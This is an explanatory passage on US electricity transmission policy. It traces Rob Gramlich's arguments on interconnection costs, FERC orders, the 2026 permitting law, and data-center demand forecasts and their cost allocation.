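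Customers also pay a great deal under the present system. Gramlich put the industry's spending on transmission at $25 billion a year in 2024, and much of it goes to small local projects. Macey (2025) argues that federal rules let utilities steer money to projects that avoid competition and protect the value of their own power plants. Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Canary Media that without better regional planning, customers would keep paying for uneconomic local lines. His support for regional planning matters because R Street has no particular stake in wind or solar power. It also suggests that who chooses the projects is a bigger problem than a lack of money.

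### Who pays to connect a power plant

Gramlich said everyone agrees that a new power plant should pay for its own "driveway", the short line from the plant to the grid. In much of the country, however, the plant could also have to pay for upgrades to the wider network. He compared this to asking one driver who enters a crowded highway to pay for a whole new lane.

On the podcast he described ten power plants that each connect for $5 million to $10 million and use up the spare capacity. The developer of the eleventh gets a bill for $50 million to $100 million and drops out. The grid operator has to study the remaining projects again, and the bill passes to another developer, who may also leave. At the top of his ranges, the eleven connections cost $200 million, or about $18 million each if the developers split the total equally.

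A sensible argument for charging the power plant is that it gives developers a reason to build where the grid has room, whereas if customers paid, they would bear the cost of badly chosen sites. Gramlich wanted Congress to ban charging the full cost of network upgrades to individual generators, but he did not think they should pay nothing. In a market with locational prices, a developer who builds behind a full line would still get a lower price for its power, and so would keep some incentive to choose a good site.

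Congress did not pass the ban. FERC's Order 2023, issued in July 2023, required grid operators to study projects in groups, divide upgrade costs within each group, and penalize many of the projects that withdraw. A single plant is now less likely to bear the full cost of an upgrade, but generators as a whole still pay most of the cost. Gramlich called the order helpful but "very modest".

### The infrastructure law and Order 1920

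The infrastructure law of November 2021 gave Gramlich part of what he had asked for. In 2009, a federal appeals court had ruled that FERC's backstop power did not apply when a state rejected a line outright. The law reversed that ruling, but FERC could still act only in corridors that the Department of Energy had designated. Gramlich had called this two-step process "potentially unworkable". The law also created a $2.5 billion fund that lets the department reserve space on new lines and resell it later.

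He had also asked for a tax credit for large lines, which would cost taxpayers about $10 billion. He said it would get most of 22 planned projects built and, with the power plants they would connect, create 1.2 million jobs. That estimate came from a report for ACEG. The credit did not become law, and House Democrats were still proposing one in February 2026, in SEEC's *Energy Bills Relief Act*. Gramlich told Energy Central that perhaps $5 billion of the new federal money could go to new transmission, which he called "a drop in the bucket".

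He had higher hopes for FERC's pending rule on regional planning, which he described in the same interview as the biggest energy policy in the country. FERC issued it as Order 1920 in May 2024, by a 2-1 vote. The Washington Examiner's *Energy regulators overhaul transmission rules in bid to accelerate clean power* reported that utilities would have to make 20-year plans that tested several future scenarios. They would also have to consider a standard set of benefits and the use of grid-enhancing technologies.

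Mark Christie, the only Republican commissioner at the time, dissented and argued that states should have to consent before their customers paid. FERC moved towards that position in a November 2024 revision, which Christie supported. If the states in a region agree on a way to share costs, the utilities must now submit it to FERC even if they prefer another. Opponents challenged the order in the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, while utilities worked on their plans to comply.

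Some utilities had told FERC to stay out of their regions. Gramlich answered that regions could plan in different ways but all had to plan, because power lines connect them.

### From EPRA to the 2026 permitting law

Order 1920 did little for lines between regions. Gramlich told Moore that FERC had "never seriously addressed" them. The Energy Permitting Reform Act (EPRA), a bill by Senators Joe Manchin and John Barrasso, would have required planning for such lines and made it easier for FERC to approve them. It would also have expanded oil and gas leasing and sped up decisions on gas exports. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on it before the session ended.

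Moore asked him why power lines had become so partisan. Gramlich recalled that George W. Bush and many other Republicans had led the push for transmission in the 2000s, and he found the reversal "a little amusing — but also depressing". He said that once one party takes up an issue, the other opposes it or withholds support to get something in return. With Republicans, he talked about reliability and the electricity that new chip factories would need.

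The second half of his explanation fits EPRA well, since the bill traded transmission for fossil fuel measures. But who stood to gain had also changed. By the 2020s, many proposed lines would carry wind and solar power, and advocates, including Gramlich, had promoted them as climate policy.

Representative Scott Peters, whose siting bill Gramlich had backed in 2021, proposed new rules on siting and cost allocation in the *Speed and Reliability Act* (2025). Two Republican and two Democratic senators released a larger bargain, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), on 30 September 2026. Congress passed it on 1 December, and the White House announced the signing two days later in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

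The law addresses all three barriers in Gramlich's testimony. Lala (2026), in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*, reports that it requires planning between regions and sets a federal framework for sharing costs, and judges that it goes further than EPRA. Developers can go to FERC if a state has neither approved nor rejected a line after a year, according to St. John (2026) in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*. The law also exempts some projects from federal environmental review if they put new cables on existing routes. Kershaw told St. John that earlier reform attempts had not dealt with planning, permitting and paying together. She works for Gramlich, but critics of the bill also liked its transmission provisions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called them "strong and necessary" while opposing the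 bill as a whole.

The group objected that BAAJA weakened environmental laws and would help fossil fuels, and it expected only "real but modest" climate benefits from the transmission measures. Some Democrats also objected to the changes to state and tribal authority, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist*. Others replied that they could get no better deal under a Republican president. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the sponsors, wanted the law to produce more renewable energy, which Trump has shown little interest in supporting, according to Portuondo (2026) in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*.

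The law will not end the argument over who pays. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called cost sharing probably the most important part of the bill and said it would make some people uncomfortable (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*).

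## Data-center demand and the case for a larger grid, 2023 to 2026

When Gramlich testified in 2021, US electricity use had barely grown for more than a decade, and he argued for new lines mainly by citing storms, clean energy and cheaper power. In December 2023 his firm published *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over*, and rising demand has been central to his case since.

The firm has published a similar report every year, sponsored by the Connected Grid Initiative, according to Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports* page. In August 2026 the page still listed the November 2025 edition, *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), as the latest. Gramlich is the last of its four authors.

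### Adding up the forecasts

Each year, 66 grid operators and utilities send FERC their forecasts of peak load on Form 714. FERC does not publish a national total, so Grid Strategies adds up the forecasts. Some filings use the wrong units. Some planning areas also lie inside others, so the staff have to decide what to leave out to avoid counting the same load twice. They also replace a filing if the planner has published a newer forecast.

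| Year of forecast | Five-year growth in summer peak, filings only | With newer forecasts added |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 GW | – |
| 2023 | 38 GW | – |
| 2024 | about 65 GW | 128 GW |
| 2025 | 150 GW | 166 GW |

The 128-gigawatt forecast was the headline figure of the 2024 edition, as in RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies' 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises*. The main chart in the 2025 edition compares the lower 2024 figure with the higher 2025 one, which exaggerates the latest increase. Forecast growth more than doubled based on filings alone but rose only 30 percent with the newer forecasts included.

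Texas accounts for much of that jump. In one year its grid operator, ERCOT, raised its forecast for the 2030 peak from 90 to 139 gigawatts, more than half of the national increase in the filings. ERCOT had already cut 62 gigawatts from the numbers its transmission companies gave it. If it had cut half as much, the national total would have been close to 200 gigawatts.

About 90 of the 166 gigawatts come from data centers. Factories add about 30, oil, gas and mining 10, and everything else, including electric cars and heating, another 30. No public utility forecast separates AI from other computing.

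### How far to trust the total

A developer who wants 1,000 megawatts for a data center can ask three utilities and build wherever the power comes first. If each utility counts the request in full, the national forecast includes 3,000 megawatts for a project that will use 1,000 at most. Jeff Tench of Vantage Data Centers, which builds data centers for technology companies, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that utilities may have to sort through ten requests for what turn out to be two projects (*Hearing to Identify Challenges to Meeting Increased Electricity Demand*, 2026). In Texas, large customers have asked for 438 gigawatts (Utility Dive, *Data Centers and the US Grid*), about five times the state's peak load.

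Utilities try to allow for this by estimating how likely each project is to go ahead, how much of the requested power it will use, and how soon. Wilson and Meyer (2025) point out in *Forecasting for Large Loads* that utilities have little history to go on. Much of the estimating is therefore guesswork.

Wilson and colleagues checked the data-center figure against outside sources. The investment bank TD Cowen had used expected chip shipments to project 65 gigawatts of growth by 2030. Cleanview, which tracks construction, listed about 60 gigawatts of planned projects. If TD Cowen's projection is right, utilities overstated data-center growth by 25 gigawatts, which Wilson and colleagues call a 40 percent overstatement, measured against the 65. Correcting for it lowers the national total by 15 percent, from 166 gigawatts to 141, and the lower total is still almost six times the 2022 forecast.

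The correction may itself be too large. TD Cowen made its projection in May 2024, and a newer chip-based model from BloombergNEF puts total US data-center demand at about 118 gigawatts by 2030 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). That total includes existing data centers, so if they used 30 to 50 gigawatts in 2025, demand would grow by about 70 to 90 gigawatts. Utilities have also underestimated growth before. In 2022 they expected peak demand to grow by 18 gigawatts by 2025, but their 2025 forecasts put the increase at 25 gigawatts.

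PJM's experience suggests the opposite. Wilson and colleagues thought PJM might add as much as 27 gigawatts to its 2030 forecast. Instead, in January 2026 PJM slightly lowered its forecasts through 2032, partly because it had vetted data-center requests more carefully, the American Public Power Association reported.

Annual energy use, a different measure from peak load, gives another reason for caution. The utilities forecast that it would rise by 29 percent between 2025 and 2030. But the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects growth of only 2 percent in both 2026 and 2027, according to Walton (2026), in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*. To reach the utilities' forecast, energy use would then have to grow by more than 7 percent a year from 2028 to 2030, about as fast as in the 1960s, when Americans were installing air conditioning. This is possible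 because many of the largest data centers will open late in the decade, but it looks unlikely.

Gramlich's own estimate was lower than his firm's. In July 2025 he told the Senate energy committee to expect demand to grow about 2 percent a year, or over 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Those two figures agree if growth is counted from 2024, when peak demand was about 820 gigawatts. The firm's corrected total of 141 gigawatts would require growth of more than 3 percent a year. He thought more efficient chips and software would hold demand down, but that cheaper computing might lead people to use more of it.

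### Why bigger lines are cheaper

In the same testimony, Gramlich said that 765-kilovolt lines cost a quarter as much to build as 230-kilovolt lines. He must have meant the cost per megawatt of capacity, since the larger line costs more per mile. Over long distances, the power a line can carry rises roughly with the square of its voltage, so a 765-kilovolt line can carry about 11 times as much as a 230-kilovolt one. If it costs three times as much to build, its cost per megawatt is about 27 percent of the smaller line's.

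This saving depends on filling the line. With the same numbers, a 765-kilovolt line that is a quarter full costs slightly more for each megawatt it delivers than a full 230-kilovolt line. Gramlich, using an estimate from his own firm, said well-planned large lines would save residential customers $6.3 billion to $10.4 billion a year after paying for the lines, or roughly $50 to $80 per household.

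Wilson and colleagues argue that lines between regions also protect customers against bad forecasts. If one region overestimates demand by a gigawatt and its neighbor underestimates it by a gigawatt, a line between them lets the second use the first's spare plants. This works when the errors are independent. A slump in AI investment would leave many regions with too much capacity at once, and the lines between them would also be surplus.

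Timing is a bigger difficulty. A data center can take a year or two to build, while a large new transmission line can take six to ten. US companies built only 888 miles of high-capacity line in 2024, compared with the roughly 5,000 miles a year that an Energy Department study called for. Gramlich answered that planners can often use existing routes, as they did for about 90 percent of the first set of long-range projects in MISO. Better cables and grid-enhancing technologies are even faster. Tench agreed that the country needed more transmission but called it "necessary, but insufficient", because the country also needed more power plants.

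### Firm power and old plants

Most of the Republicans who spoke at the hearing wanted to address power plants first. The chairman, Mike Lee of Utah, said wind and solar work only about a third of the time, and that the country would retire 24 gigawatts of coal plants by 2028 and add just 5 gigawatts of gas. James Risch of Idaho favored nuclear power. John Hoeven of North Dakota wanted to keep coal plants open much longer while companies learned to build reactors at a reasonable cost.

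Peter Huntsman, who runs a large chemical company, said that every wind turbine needs a backup plant that sits idle most of the time, so customers pay for two systems. He said his company paid about six times as much for electricity in Germany as in the United States. German prices also include carbon costs and reflect the loss of cheap Russian gas, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of renewable energy.

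Gramlich agreed that the grid needs firm power, which comes from plants that can run whenever they are needed. He cited PJM's ratings of how much each type of plant contributes when supplies are tight: 95 percent of capacity for nuclear, 83 for coal, 74 for the more efficient type of gas plant and 60 for the simpler type. Gas scores lower partly because wells and pipelines can freeze. He also cited 69 percent for offshore wind but left out solar, which PJM rated at only about 10 percent.

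After the hearing, he answered Huntsman's argument in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Mr. Rob Gramlich*. He wrote that the whole fleet has to meet the whole load, so individual wind farms do not need their own backup, and firm plants need not run very often. Huntsman was partly right, because customers still have to pay for a gas plant that rarely runs. Adding wind and solar to such a system saves money only if the fuel they save is worth more than they cost.

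Gramlich's argument about timing was stronger. Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, said that a large gas plant ordered that day would probably not open before 2032, and new reactors would take longer. Wind, solar and batteries were most of what developers could finish by 2030. But the long wait for new plants is also a good argument for keeping old ones open.

The Energy Department made that case in a July 2025 study, warning that the risk of blackouts could rise a hundredfold by 2030. Gramlich objected to the study's assumptions about which plants would close and which would open, and compared them with EIA data.

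| Change in capacity by 2030 | Energy Department study | EIA data |
|---|---|---|
| Retirements | 104 GW | 52 GW |
| New firm plants and batteries | 56 GW | 109 GW |
| Net change | −48 GW | +57 GW |

The difference of 105 gigawatts is about as large as the growth in demand that Gramlich expected. The department counted only new projects that were under construction or had signed connection agreements. That is reasonable for a stress test but makes a poor forecast, because developers will sign more agreements before 2030. The EIA figures, however, are probably too optimistic, because batteries make up 60 percent of the additions and usually run for only a few hours, and owners may not yet have reported every plant they will close.

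The department was also using its emergency power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order individual plants to stay open. Gramlich called this micromanagement. He said customers would have to pay for plants that cost more to run than they were worth, and that owners were already delaying closures because of high market prices. He told the committee to leave the choice of power plants to the states, although he had long wanted federal authority to override states on power lines. Still, if a shortage did come, keeping an old plant open for a few years would cost far less than a long blackout.

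### Data centers with their own power plants

Gramlich called on-site generation "a last resort option". Every power plant breaks down sometimes, and on the grid other plants make up the lost power, but a data center that relies only on its own generation has to buy backup generators.

Suppose a data center needs 1,000 megawatts and buys ten gas turbines of 100 megawatts, each out of service 5 percent of the time. All ten would be running at once only 60 percent of the time. With four extra turbines, the site would be short of power for about four hours a year, but the owner would have bought 40 percent more capacity than the site needs. A large grid usually needs only 15 to 20 percent extra capacity. The calculation assumes that the turbines fail independently, but a frozen pipeline would stop them all.

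Tench said that a Virginia utility had planned to supply 100 megawatts to a Vantage site, then announced during construction that the power would not be available for five to seven years. The site happened to be on a large gas pipeline, and within 18 months Vantage had a power plant running there with no connection to the grid. Tench said the company would still rather use grid power. It now buys turbines and gas engines that it can put on trailers and run for two or three years while it waits for a grid connection.

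His account supports Gramlich's view that on-site power is a second choice, but more developers are choosing it. According to figures from the research firm Wood Mackenzie, cited by Wilson and colleagues, only 9 percent of planned data centers include their own generation, but those projects account for a third of planned capacity. Wilden (2026), in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*, reports that Bank of America analysts expect more reliance on on-site gas and batteries through 2030. Gramlich predicted that on-site plants would provide only a small part of total supply. That could hold for the country as a whole, since a third of 65 to 90 gigawatts is 2 or 3 percent of the projected national peak, but it already looks doubtful for data centers.

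### Data centers that can cut back

Gramlich saw more promise in data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is in trouble. If two 500-megawatt lines serve a site, planners have to assume that one may fail, so they will guarantee the site only 500 megawatts. A data center that agrees to cut its use as soon as a line fails can draw up to 1,000 megawatts the rest of the time. Gramlich said some of the failures planners guard against might happen once in three years. This arrangement resembles the conditional firm service that wind advocates promoted two decades earlier.

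He admitted in his written answers that this was "easier said than done". He had seen few data centers other than cryptocurrency miners cut their use when power prices rose, because the computing was worth far more than the payment for stopping. He thought a faster connection was a better incentive because the industry valued speed most. FERC has now allowed the Southwest Power Pool to offer large customers a service that it can interrupt.

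Uncontrolled cuts in data centers' electricity use are dangerous. Wilson and colleagues describe a 450-megawatt data center whose demand dropped to 7 megawatts in 36 seconds. Data centers also switch to backup power when a lightning strike briefly disturbs the voltage, which suddenly leaves the grid with too much power. Early wind turbines disconnected in a similar way, but that left the grid with too little. The reliability body NERC has since required the industry to act on the problem.

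### Who pays for the data centers

Huntsman told the senators that companies with trillion-dollar balance sheets could always afford power, and that households would pay the highest price for whatever was left. Gramlich wrote that most states with many data-center requests were dealing with this by requiring firm financial commitments. He did not want states to treat data centers as less valuable than other large customers, because almost every American uses them all day through a phone.

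Indiana Michigan Power requires new large customers to sign up for at least 12 years and pay for at least 80 percent of the capacity they reserve. A data center that reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses 300 has to pay for 800. This discourages speculative requests and protects other customers if a project shrinks after the utility has built for it.

It does not protect them from higher prices across a whole market. The cost of PJM's capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and PJM's independent market monitor later named data-center growth as the main reason for tight supplies and high prices. Grid Strategies estimated that connecting waiting power plants faster could have saved up to $7 billion in that auction. Both explanations may be right, because new demand raises prices most when new supply cannot connect to the grid.

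On 18 June 2026, FERC found that the major grid operators' rules for connecting large customers appeared inadequate and ordered the operators to fix or defend them. It wanted quicker studies that considered alternative transmission technologies, safeguards against shifting costs to other customers, rules for data centers with power plants on site, and new services for customers who can reduce their power use. Gramlich had argued for flexible connections and wider use of new grid technologies a year earlier. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

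In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Gramlich had raised similar concerns in 2025, when he wrote that retail customers were a matter for the states and that data centers deserved the same treatment as other large loads. In November, PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).
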